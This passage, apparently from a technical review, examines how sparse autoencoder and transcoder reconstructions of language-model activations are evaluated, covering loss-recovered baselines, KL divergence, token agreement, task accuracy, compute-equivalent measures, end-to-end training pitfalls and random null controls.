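Some of these baseline losses are worse than the loss from uniform guessing. Gemma has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of 12.45 nats. Zeroing the residual stream at the last layer gives almost exactly this loss, because nothing is left to predict from. Zeroing it at layer 13 gives 30.36, which means that the later layers turn the zeroed stream into confident predictions of the wrong token. A reconstruction at layer 13 so bad that the network guessed uniformly would therefore still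 score 64% loss recovered.

The same increase in loss also gets a different score when the baseline changes. A splice that raised Gemma's loss by one nat would score 96% at layer 13 and 90% at layer 27.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) raises the basic objection to zero ablation, which is that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Researchers have several alternatives.

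| Ablation | What replaces the activation | What the later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | A signal that may never occur in normal running |
| Mean | The average over some reference set of inputs | A typical level, with no information about this text |
| Resampling | The activation from a different input | A realistic signal about the wrong text |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss | The least harmful signal that is the same for every text |

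The same splice scores lower when the ablation raises the loss less. In the invented example, the splice would score 83% if mean ablation gave a loss of 8, and 67% if ablation with the optimal constant gave a loss of 5. No other constant gives a lower score, because the optimal constant by definition raises the loss least.

Mean ablation is also closer than zero ablation to an SAE that explains nothing. An SAE made sparse enough has no active parts and outputs the same constant whatever the text. The constant that minimises squared error is the mean activation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that as an SAE approaches this limit, its score tends to zero with a mean baseline but to some positive value with a zero baseline. So part of a score based on zero ablation comes from reproducing the mean activation.

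The best measurements of how much the choice of baseline matters come from experiments on circuits. A circuit is a small set of components that is supposed to carry out one task, and researchers test it by ablating everything outside it. A much-studied example is the circuit in GPT-2 small for sentences like "Anna and Tom were at the bank, and Tom handed the form to", which should continue with "Anna". In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this circuit scored systematically lower with resampling than with mean ablation. The difference was statistically clear when the researchers ablated whole components, but not when they ablated the connections between them. The score also rose steadily with the number of texts used to compute the mean, so "mean ablation" does not fully specify a baseline.

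*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses the same model and task to look for backup heads, the parts of attention layers that take over when others fail. When heads were ranked by the effect of ablating each one alone, a true backup ranked above another head 60% of the time with zero ablation, 69% with resampling and 75% with mean ablation, compared with 50% by chance. The paper's own method, which ablates heads in combination, was less sensitive to the choice of replacement and scored 94% to 97%.

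A harsher ablation tends to lower the score in a circuit test, because it applies to everything outside the circuit. But it raises loss recovered, where the ablation only sets the bottom of the scale and a lower bottom gives the same reconstruction a higher score. A researcher who wants a demanding replacement test should therefore choose the mildest ablation that still removes the information.

### When ablation barely hurts

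A mild ablation can also cause problems. Zeroing one MLP or one attention layer leaves the other layers' contributions in place and often raises the loss only slightly, so the ratio's denominator is tiny. The following table shows how a hypothetical splice that adds 0.02 nats would score at each site, based on the rise in loss from Rajamanoharan and colleagues' figures.

| Site | Rise in loss from zeroing it (nats) | Score of a splice that adds 0.02 nats |
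|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, layer 13, residual stream | 27.82 | 99.9% |
| Gemma-7B, layer 27, MLP | 23.57 | 99.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 20, MLP | 0.132 | 85% |
| Gemma-7B, layer 13, MLP | 0.045 | 56% |
| Gemma-7B, layer 13, attention | 0.014 | −43% |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 28, attention | 0.006 | −228% |

The harm to the network is the same in every row. In the last row, an error of 0.001 nats in measuring the spliced loss would change the score by 16 percentage points.

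Rajamanoharan and colleagues found SAEs that scored above 100% at the attention output in layer 27 of Gemma-7B. The text they used was not identical to Gemma's training data, and replacing the attention output with its mean lowered the loss on that text. If this mean ablation were the baseline, the denominator of loss recovered would be negative. A reconstruction that raised the loss would then score above 100%, and worse reconstructions would score higher.

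A low score at such a site is poor evidence against a decomposition, and a high score is also hard to interpret. The layer may compute something that rarely helps predict this text, or other layers may compensate when it is removed. The average loss can't distinguish these cases.

### Different scores under the same name

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, uses the label "CE rec", for recovered cross-entropy, for a quantity that involves no ablation at all:

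$$2 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{original}}}$$

This formula gives 100% when the splice leaves the loss unchanged and 0% when the loss doubles. The hypothetical splice that raised the loss from 2 to 3 would score 50% by this formula and 91% by the usual one. The log's author warns readers to convert its figures before comparing them with those in other papers. Converting them requires both the original and the ablated loss.

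*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* introduces SAEs with far fewer stored numbers than usual and uses another variant of loss recovered to evaluate them. In its headline result, the most compressed SAE for Qwen2.5-3B retains 84% of the loss recovered by an ordinary ("dense") SAE, not 84% of the original network's performance. If the dense SAE recovered 90%, the compressed one would recover about 76%.

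Scores for reconstruction error have the same weakness as loss recovered, since they also divide by a quantity that varies from model to model. The research log compares SAEs with eight active parts per token in the middle layers of two Pythia models, one with 70 million parameters and one with 410 million. The explained variance, which is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations, was 81% for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one. The larger model scored higher even though its squared error per token was almost four times as large, because its activations had 18 times the variance. Splicing in the reconstructions raised the smaller model's loss by 66% and the larger one's by 76.5%.

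This last comparison is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap and the SAEs had little training. In a separate test with 32 active parts and ten times the training data, the splice harmed the larger model slightly less than the smaller one.

One remedy is to report the rise in loss in nats, without dividing it by the rise from ablation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest this because it allows direct comparison between sites in the same model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does so for nine models, and a standard SAE raises the loss by between 0.08 nats (Gemma-2-9B) and 0.24 nats (Pythia-6.9B). For Qwen-2.5-7B, the researchers cut the rise by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, by having the SAE reconstruct everything except the direction in which activations vary most, and restoring that direction afterwards. If ablation raised the loss by 10 nats, the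 same improvement would only move loss recovered from 98.8% to 99.4%.

### The argument over zero ablation

When Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues announced an early version of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) on the AI Alignment Forum, Leo Gao of OpenAI asked in the comments why zero ablation should be the relevant baseline. In Gao's experiments, zero ablation made the loss drastically worse. Gao guessed that GPT-2 would recover 90% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, even though it explains only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do.

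Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the paper, largely agreed. Nanda called the zero-ablation baseline "pretty sketchy" and preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. Conmy didn't think zero ablation was a great baseline either. The team had kept it mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and partly because it is a bit easier to explain, since a mean baseline requires saying which inputs the mean comes from.

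A better defence of the baseline is that the paper compares two types of SAE at the same site in the same model. The original and ablated losses are therefore fixed, and the score is a linear function of the spliced loss. Another baseline would change the numbers on the axis but not the curves' relative positions.

This is correct, and it supports the paper's conclusion that one type of SAE is better than the other. It doesn't support comparisons between sites, models or papers with different baselines, or justify treating 98% as the share of the network that an SAE has explained, as someone arguing for completeness would want to do. The team published the original and zero-ablated losses so that readers could rescale the results, and used the plain rise in loss in its next paper.

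### Pretraining compute recovered

Raw nats have a drawback too, because a given rise in loss is a bigger setback for a good model than for a bad one. Language models improve quickly at first and then very slowly. Their loss approximately follows a power law in the amount of computation spent on training,

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the compute, $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of training can get below, and $\alpha$ is small. To see the effect, ignore the floor and let $\alpha$ be 0.05. A tenth of the compute then multiplies the loss by $10^{0.05}$, or about 1.12. A model with a loss of 2 nats would have had 2.24 if its developers had spent a tenth as much. With a zero-ablated loss of 13, a splice that raised the loss to 2.24 would score 97.8%. On the same curve, the splice that took the loss to 3 and scored 91% would match a model with about one three-thousandth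 of the compute.

In the forum thread, Gao proposed measuring splices on this scale. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) then did so for GPT-4, using an SAE with 16 million parts trained on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. Splicing in the SAE's reconstruction raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% as much compute. The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, a figure the paper gives only in a footnote. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) later cited the 10% figure as an example of how much performance is lost by using interpretable parts.

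Braun and colleagues used the measure in May 2026 for their small language model, which has 67 million parameters. They read it off the model's own training curve:

1. Record the original model's loss on held-out text throughout its training.
2. Measure the loss of the reconstructed model on held-out text.
3. Find the point in training at which the original had the same loss.
4. Divide the compute spent up to that point by the total.

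They obtained several figures because they ran the decomposition with different rules for which pieces stay on. They do not report loss recovered, and they do not need to choose a baseline activation because they ablate pieces of weights. For illustration, the last column below uses a uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens as the baseline, which gives a loss of 10.83 nats.

| Pieces left on | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered | Loss recovered against a uniform guess |
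|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces, without the small remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| Important pieces, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.4% |
| Every piece with any predicted importance | 2.94 | 11.8% | 97.2% |
| Pieces with predicted importance above one half | 3.02 | 8.0% | 96.2% |

Every row scores above 96% in the last column, including the row equivalent to stopping training after 8% of the run. Predicting tokens from their frequencies alone would give a much lower loss than 10.83 nats, so using that loss as the baseline would give lower scores for the same model.

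The compute scale is also steep near the top. The first 0.01-nat increase in loss, from 2.71 to 2.72, lowers the score by 17.6 percentage points. A decomposition could therefore score quite poorly even if its effect on the text a model writes is imperceptible.

### Objections to the compute measure

Conmy objected in the same thread that the measure is demanding, because it requires facts about other, smaller models as well as the SAE. Gao replied that smaller models take little compute compared with the big one and that many model series already include them. This is less helpful to outsiders studying a model whose developer has published neither a training curve nor smaller versions. Conmy also worried that figures would not transfer between sites, since splicing at an attention layer usually raises the loss much less than splicing into the residual stream. He withdrew this objection after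 Gao pointed out that any measure based on reconstruction has the same problem. Different parts of a model carry different amounts of important information. Two years later, Braun and colleagues knew of only one other method with a published figure, the GPT-4 SAE.

Braun and colleagues compare their range of 8% to 27% favourably with the 10% for GPT-4, since they replaced weights throughout the network and Gao and colleagues replaced the signal at a single layer. This is a fair point, but the models differ enormously in size and the two groups defined the measure differently. Gao and colleagues estimate how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss, whereas Braun and colleagues find when their own model passed that loss on the way to a better one. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss, so a model halfway through a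 long run tends to be worse than one that finished a run half as long. When that happens, reading the figure off the model's own training curve gives a higher percentage.

When no training curve is available, a smaller model from the same family can serve as a rough substitute. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives the losses of four Pythia models on the same number of predictions. Splicing a standard SAE into the model with 6.9 billion parameters raises its loss from 2.97 to 3.20 nats, close to the 3.19 of the unmodified model with 1.4 billion parameters. The Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of text, so the larger model with the SAE performs about as well as a model trained with one-fifth of the compute.

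A more basic objection is that two models with the same average loss can fail in very different ways. A model whose training stopped early is a little worse at nearly everything and has yet to learn many rare facts and skills. A spliced model may have kept most of those facts and skills but lost a few things completely, depending on which directions the SAE failed to learn. For the same reason, a figure of 10% doesn't mean that the SAE found 10% of what the network uses. It may have found most of the parts but reproduced their strengths inaccurately, or missed many parts that each matter on only a few tokens.

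## Matching the loss versus matching the behaviour

Two networks with the same loss can behave quite differently, because the loss at each position depends only on the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. It doesn't measure how the network divides the remaining probability among other tokens, and it is a poor guide to what the network would write on its own. Researchers therefore also use several stricter measures.

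### Comparing all the probabilities

Suppose that the original network gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced network gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is the correct one, both networks have a loss of 0.69 nats, and the splice looks perfect. KL divergence compares the whole distributions:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the original network's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the spliced network's. The sum is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example, the sum is $0.4\ln 4 + 0.1\ln\tfrac14 = 0.3\ln 4$, or about 0.42 nats.

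KL divergence is also the average rise in loss on text generated by the original network. If the next token were sampled from the original's distribution, the splice would leave the loss unchanged 50% of the time, raise it by 1.39 nats 40% of the time and lower it by 1.39 nats 10% of the time, an average rise of 0.42 nats. On text that people wrote, the rise in loss can be larger or smaller than the KL divergence.

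Some researchers think KL divergence is too strict. If a splice makes the correct token much less likely, it has probably lost something worth explaining. But a difference in how probability is spread among the wrong tokens may be noise, and a decomposition that reproduced that noise would need more parts without being a better explanation.

KL divergence discounts some of this noise because it weights each token by its probability under the original network. A token that falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds only 0.002 nats. But if the splice raises the same token from 0.001 to 0.1, the divergence is about 0.1 nats, because the other tokens' probabilities must fall. Wrong tokens can also matter, because when a network is confidently wrong, its particular mistake is part of its behaviour, and a splice that makes a different mistake hasn't reproduced that behaviour. Still, nobody has established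 how much divergence is harmless, and a figure in nats is hard to judge without a comparison, such as the effect of a random error of the same size.

### From single tokens to whole texts

Token agreement is the share of positions at which both networks have the same most likely token. It is easy to understand but crude. The three-token example passes because the first token remains the most likely. A token whose probability drops from 0.9 to 0.4 may also remain the most likely, while a change in two tokens' probabilities from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 counts as a failure.

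Agreement also depends heavily on how predictable the text is. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a version further trained to reason at length before answering. They put the older model's MLPs into the reasoning model and added a small transcoder at each of the 28 layers to supply the changes from that training. They measured agreement with the reasoning model on five million tokens of text that model had generated.

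| Network | Agreement with the reasoning model |
|---|---|
| Older model, unchanged | 60.8% |
| Reasoning model with the older MLPs | 71.5% |
| The same with transcoders, 0.1 parts active per layer | 86.4% |
| The same with transcoders, 10 parts active per layer | 90.8% |
| The same with the MLPs retrained directly, no transcoders | 91.5% |

The second row shows that a network can choose most of the same tokens as another model without behaving like it. This network agreed with the reasoning model on more than 70% of tokens, but its answers were about as short as the older model's and it showed little sign of reasoning. Most tokens in a chain of reasoning are ordinary words that any competent model would predict, and so few tokens start a new line of thought that they hardly affect the percentage.

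In all of these measurements, both networks receive the same text as input. In free-running generation, each network's input includes its own earlier output, so one different word can change the rest of the text. If the networks disagree on 9.2% of tokens, and the disagreements are independent, their outputs will still be identical after 20 tokens only about 15% of the time. Long outputs are therefore very unlikely to match exactly, so researchers look at their quality instead. The networks with transcoders stayed coherent for thousands of tokens, and the length of their answers varied across benchmarks as the reasoning model's did, from about 4,000 tokens on one set of mathematics problems to about 13,000 on a harder one.

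Reading samples is a much weaker check than comparing losses. Braun and colleagues thought that their decomposed model's texts resembled the original's in most cases, even though its loss only matched that of an original model stopped after 8% to 27% of its training.

### Accuracy on tasks

Task scores come closest to what most people mean by behaviour, but they can stay high even when the reconstruction is very poor. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* reports several measures for SAEs at different layers of Llama-3-8B. The table gives KL divergence in nats, converted from bits. PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) offer two answers per question, so guessing scores 50%. HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) offers four, so guessing scores 25%.

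| Layer spliced | KL divergence | Token agreement | PIQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0 | 100% | 80.4% | 70.5% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 8.35 | 0.8% | 48.7% | 50.3% | 27.3% |
| 12 | 5.33 | 14.7% | 50.2% | 52.6% | 30.6% |
| 20 | 2.68 | 36.2% | 63.5% | 56.0% | 44.1% |
| 24 | 2.05 | 46.6% | 73.6% | 64.6% | 54.1% |
| 28 | 2.12 | 49.6% | 76.2% | 59.2% | 56.2% |
| 30 | 0.77 | 67.0% | 76.2% | 61.9% | 58.2% |

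These SAEs were designed to keep 192 directions active, but the experiment kept only 64, and it used passages of just 32 tokens for the first two measures. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the measures with each other than for judging the SAEs.

With the splice at layer 24, the network predicts a different token from the original more than half the time but loses only seven points on PIQA, because choosing between two answers is much easier than ranking 128,000 tokens. The measures also rank the splices differently. Layer 24 does better than layer 28 on KL divergence and WinoGrande but worse on the rest. Layer 30 has by far the lowest KL divergence but does worse than layer 24 on WinoGrande. Some of this may be sampling noise, but there is no reason to expect a single ranking, since each task depends on different information.

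A task score is informative only if the original model can do the task. GPT-2 scored 51.0% on WinoGrande and 51.7% with an SAE spliced in. Guessing would score about 50%, so GPT-2 had no ability on this task for the splice to damage.

### Splices that beat the original

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions improve the network's predictions. For each token, the method uses gradients to find the layer whose activation most affects the prediction, and splices in a reconstruction at that layer only. In Llama-3.2-1B, with 64 active directions, this lowered the loss by 0.20 nats, and loss recovered was 103%. The method doesn't require the correct answer, since the loss still fell by 0.21 nats when the layer was chosen using the model's own top prediction instead of the true next token.

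KL divergence ranks the two SAEs in the opposite order. Zeng and colleagues report 495 for their SAE and 109 for the ordinary SAE at a fixed layer, the one that raised the loss by 0.10 nats. They give no unit, and 495 nats per token isn't credible for a network that predicts text this well. The formula they give for their training code divides the total by the number of passages, not the number of tokens, and each passage is 512 tokens long. If the reported figures were calculated the same way, they equal about 0.97 nats per token for the new SAE and 0.21 for the ordinary one.

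A network can get better at predicting text while moving away from the original if the original was underconfident. Suppose the original gives a token a probability of 0.5 in situations where that token comes next 70% of the time. Raising the probability to 0.7 lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.61 nats but raises the KL divergence from zero to 0.09. The splice seems to have had a similar effect, increasing the network's confidence in the original's top predictions. It lowered the loss by 0.44 nats on tokens where the top prediction was right and raised it by 0.14 where it was wrong.

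Zeng and colleagues argue that the high KL divergence reflects this sharpening rather than a corrupted reconstruction. That is reasonable if the aim is better predictions, but a splice meant to explain the original network should match its output even where that output is worse. When Zeng and colleagues took the part of the SAE's error at right angles to the gradient, which to a first approximation shouldn't affect the prediction, and added it back to the reconstruction, the loss rose by 0.33 nats. So the SAE had discarded something that affects the original network's output, harmfully on average, and a complete decomposition would have to include it.

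This splice gets a higher loss-recovered score than a perfect copy of the network would. Zeng and colleagues believe nobody had reported this effect for SAEs before, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already found scores above 100% at one site in Gemma-7B. Reporting the absolute change in loss would partly fix the problem, and reporting KL divergence as well is better.

### Replacing many layers at once

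Most splices so far replaced a single signal. When researchers replace many layers, each layer adds its own error to the errors it inherits. A simple model of this is

$$\delta_\ell = g\,\delta_{\ell-1} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\delta_\ell$ is the total error after layer $\ell$, $\varepsilon$ is the new error at each layer, and $g$ is the factor by which a layer magnifies or shrinks the error that reaches it. After 17 layers, the total is about $5\varepsilon$ if $g$ is 0.8, $17\varepsilon$ if it is 1 and $106\varepsilon$ if it is 1.2. Small differences in how a network treats errors can therefore matter more than the quality of any one reconstruction.

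In real networks, $g$ varies from layer to layer. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* tracked the error from a single splice through the later layers of Llama-3-8B. Errors from layers 4 and 8 grew severely within one or two layers, while those from layers 24 to 30 grew very little or not at all. The late reconstructions were also more accurate to begin with, so having fewer layers ahead of them was not their only advantage.

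The new error $\varepsilon$ also varies, because a transcoder that does very well on the original network's activations may do badly on the distorted ones it receives in a full replacement.

The best-known measurement of the combined effect comes from Ameisen and colleagues (2025), who replaced all 17 MLPs in their 18-layer model (the first layer has none) and reported 50% agreement. They drew prompts and target tokens at random from a public dataset of varied text, and kept only correct predictions made with less than 80% confidence to filter out "boring" tokens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the result as about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large public text collection, which makes it sound like a rate for ordinary text.

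The match rate of one half can't easily be converted into a rate for unfiltered text, because the sample left out the original model's confident predictions and its mistakes. Leaving out the confident predictions removes many easy matches, while leaving out the mistakes probably removes some of the hardest cases, where several tokens are almost equally likely. Since the original was right on every prompt in the sample, the replacement got half of these moderately difficult predictions wrong. Matching the other half is a considerable achievement, and the rate rose with the size of the transcoder, but the result falls well short of a complete account of the MLPs.

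Results from image models are similar. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs it studied in FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image in four passes, so errors could build up across passes as well as layers. The images kept their composition, object placement and style, but fine textures and small objects changed. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested image classifiers that process patches of the image together with one summary token, which they use to predict the class. Replacing every MLP for the summary token alone left accuracy essentially unchanged, but replacing them for all tokens clearly lowered it. The summary-token test was easy because that token could still collect information from patches that the original network had processed.

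Transcoders can match a model's activations closely without matching its behaviour. Hu and colleagues trained their transcoders to match the reasoning model's activations and its final probabilities, and added a third term called a bridging loss. For this term, they ran one network up to some layer, fed the resulting activation through the remaining layers of the other, and penalised the KL divergence of the output. They then tested mixed networks, in which only the first few layers, the last few or a single layer had transcoders. With the bridging loss, every mixed network diverged less from the reasoning model than the full replacement did. When they trained without it, the error in the activations stayed low, but the KL divergence of the mixed networks rose substantially.

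Squared error weights all directions in an activation equally, but the later layers are very sensitive to some directions and barely affected by others. This may be why, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, doubling the number of active directions from 80 to 160 had little effect on the share of variance the SAEs explained, but generally reduced the increase in loss from swapping in their reconstructions.

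### Training on the test

If the output is what matters, the reconstruction can be trained to match it, which researchers call end-to-end training. They run the network with the reconstruction spliced in and adjust the reconstruction to reduce the KL divergence from the original network's output. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that a round of such training can improve how well a network performs with the transcoder in place. Zeng and colleagues trained their SAE this way for about 20 million tokens, and the KL divergence fell by 80%. The spliced network's loss went from 0.20 nats below the original's to 0.07 nats above it.

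They kept the encoder fixed and changed only the decoder. For a given activation, the same parts were active at the same strengths before and after, and only the directions those parts wrote changed. KL divergence improved fivefold without any added parts, so the lower divergence here does not mean that less is missing from the list of parts.

End-to-end training also weakens the test as evidence. Transcoders trained to match each layer's output have little room to differ from the original layers, but transcoders trained only to match the final output can make an error at layer 3 and cancel it at layer 5. The cancellation works only when both layers are replaced, so a mixture of original and replaced layers can expose it. This is a likely reason the transcoders of Hu and colleagues did worse in mixed networks when trained without the bridging loss, even though the final output was still one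 of their training targets.

Braun and colleagues tested for this kind of overfitting in an appendix to their May 2026 report. They trained transcoders on the KL divergence of the output and tested them under three protocols. In the first, each transcoder received the original network's activations; in the second, each received the outputs of earlier transcoders; and in the third, only one layer was replaced at a time. A faithful replacement should do about equally well in all three. The transcoders overfitted to their training objective, but the group's own weight decomposition did not.

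The group had claimed that its weight decomposition increased the loss less than transcoders did at equal sparsity. This was true when each method was trained in its usual way, but in the same comparison the lead disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objectives. Part of the original lead therefore came from training on the quantity that the test measured.

Training on the output doesn't have to cause overfitting. Braun and colleagues also train on the output, but at each training step they ablate pieces in a random subset of the weight matrices and leave the others intact, so the pieces have to work in many different mixtures. The bridging loss serves a similar purpose. It covers only a few dozen of the about 270 million possible mixtures of original and replaced layers in a 28-layer network, but apparently even those help a great deal.

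Training end to end may also make the parts harder to interpret. Braun and colleagues gave a language model several texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Parts from their own method did about as well as those from transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than those from transcoders trained end to end. The parts all came from one small model, and the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, so it would be good to see it repeated.

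### Rare and unfamiliar inputs

These measures are usually averages, and an average can hide a complete failure on rare inputs. If a splice adds 10 nats to the loss on one token in 10,000, the average rises by only 0.001 nats. The splice may have removed all of the network's knowledge of some subject without this showing in the published scores.

An experiment in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* shows how little rare directions can affect the average loss. The SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B has 131,072 directions. The researchers counted how often each was among the 64 active directions in 2.24 million tokens of web text, then removed those that appeared fewer than 50 times. This removed about 17,400 more directions than removing only those that never appeared. On new text, 89% of the 32-token passages would have used at least one direction outside the reduced set, but the average loss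 rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits.

When a direction is missing, the next strongest replaces it among the 64, usually with little effect. The removed directions may be nearly useless, or some may be essential on a few tokens. The average could be the same in either case, so a decomposition that lacked all 17,400 would pass the same test with the same score.

Fidelity scores measured on one kind of text may also not hold for another. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* presents SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. The researchers trained the SAEs on educational web pages, evaluated them on held-out pages from the same collection, and then used them to make the models refuse requests. Refusals are rare on educational web pages, so the fidelity scores are weak evidence of how well the SAEs reconstruct the models' activations during a refusal. The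 steering worked, which shows that some SAE directions affect refusal, but the SAEs could still miss other things involved in it.

Hu and colleagues handled a change of data more carefully. Their transcoders were trained on text from one reasoning model but had to match another, so some disagreement was inevitable. To estimate how much, they retrained the full MLPs on the same text without any sparsity. The retrained MLPs agreed with the target on 91.5% of tokens, against 90.8% for the best transcoders, so most of the remaining disagreement came from the data. On four mathematics and science benchmarks, the transcoders typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added, and their shortfall was comparable to that of the retrained MLPs. This result is among the better evidence that a replacement can preserve a demanding behaviour, but it concerns only the difference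 between two models, because the older model's dense MLPs were still in place.

### A proposed certificate

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, from June 2026, proposes a formal guarantee that an SAE preserves a network's predictive behaviour. It derives an upper limit on the original network's expected loss by way of the spliced network:

$$R(M) \le \hat{R}(h) + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\hat{\eta} + \text{sampling terms}$$

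$\hat{R}(h)$ is the measured loss of the spliced network when it uses only directions that were active on a separate calibration text. $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the absolute difference between the original network's loss and the loss with the full SAE, averaged over passages. $\hat{\eta}$ is the share of passages that need a direction outside the calibrated set, and $\Delta$ is the largest difference in loss that such a passage could cause, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. The sampling terms shrink as the test set grows. An SAE is certified if the limit is below the loss of uniform guessing.

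The separate terms help with diagnosis and avoid two of the problems above. The gap is an absolute difference, so a splice that improves on the original still counts as a departure from it, and $\hat{\eta}$ gives explicit weight to passages that need unfamiliar directions.

The standard for passing is too low. With 10,000 test passages, the SAE at layer 30 gives an upper limit of 7.9 bits on the original network's loss, or 13.7 in a more conservative version. The original network's actual loss is 5.3 bits, and uniform guessing has a loss of 17.0. With 450,000 passages, even the SAE at layer 20 passes the conservative version, although the spliced network has a loss of 8.7 bits and agrees with the original on only 36% of tokens. Bounding the original's loss also doesn't require an SAE. As the paper acknowledges, measuring that loss directly on the same 10,000 passages gives a limit of 5.5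 bits.

The certificate also depends only on loss, so the gap would be zero in the three-token example, where the loss is unchanged despite a KL divergence of 0.42 nats. A standard based on KL divergence, with a threshold set close to the original's behaviour instead of close to guessing, would be much harder to meet and much more informative.

The paper's test on unfamiliar data is less informative than it looks. The certificates held when the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens in English text at random, but failed on sequences of entirely random tokens. No network can predict uniformly random tokens better than uniform guessing, so the certificate would fail on them even for a perfect reconstruction. Computer code or a less common language would be a better test, because the original network can still predict those well and a faulty reconstruction could do worse.

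## Whether a meaningless decomposition would also pass

A good splice score is evidence for a decomposition only if worse decompositions would probably have scored badly. Testing one trained SAE can't show this. Researchers can help check it by running the same test on a null control, a decomposition they know to be meaningless. In a rescue experiment, the empty vector is the equivalent control.

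A geneticist makes an empty vector by leaving the gene out, but the equivalent for a decomposition is less obvious. An SAE with no active parts outputs the mean activation, which mean ablation already tests. A more demanding control keeps everything that might help a decomposition pass even if it were meaningless, such as the numbers of directions and active parts, and randomises what is supposed to be meaningful.

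### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three controls of this kind. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 directions on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, and trained the controls on the same data with the same settings:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns, so training decides which directions to use for each activation and how strongly.
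- **Frozen encoder.** Each part responds to a random pattern in the activation. Training sets the threshold at which it becomes active and the direction that it adds.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

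They compared the controls with the trained SAEs on four measures. Reconstruction is the explained variance. For interpretability, a language model describes when a part is active, and a second model uses the description to predict which texts activate the part. Sparse probing tests how well the single most relevant part identifies a concept, such as the language of a text. Causal editing copies parts from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, and checks that its answer for the language spoken there is still French.

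The controls' headline scores were close to those of a trained SAE: 0.79 against 0.85 on reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

However, the headline takes the best control for each measure separately, and no single control did that well on all of them. These are the results for one SAE design with 160 active parts:

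| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, directions spread like real activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, directions spread evenly | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Random directions can explain 43% of the variance because the SAE can select a different set of 160 directions for every token, and their small contributions add up. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream, a random vector has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with the closest of 73,728 random directions, so that direction accounts for less than 1% of the vector's squared length.

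Some of the other scores look impressive only because the baseline is too low. Korznikov and colleagues compare probing accuracy with the 0.50 expected from guessing. A more useful baseline is the 0.65 that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) report in *SAEBench* for probes that used raw entries of the residual stream at the same layer. The frozen encoder scores below that, and the soft-frozen decoder barely above it.

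Causal editing also has a high baseline score, because it averages the success of the edit with the preservation of other facts. An edit that does nothing preserves all the other facts, so it should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder that had collapsed, with zero explained variance and chance-level probing accuracy, still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

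The trained SAEs also beat the controls more often than the headline suggests. Across two models and three layers, they did statistically significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The case against interpretability scores and probing is therefore fairly strong, but the properly random controls were much worse than the trained SAEs at reconstruction.

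### Two objections to the random controls

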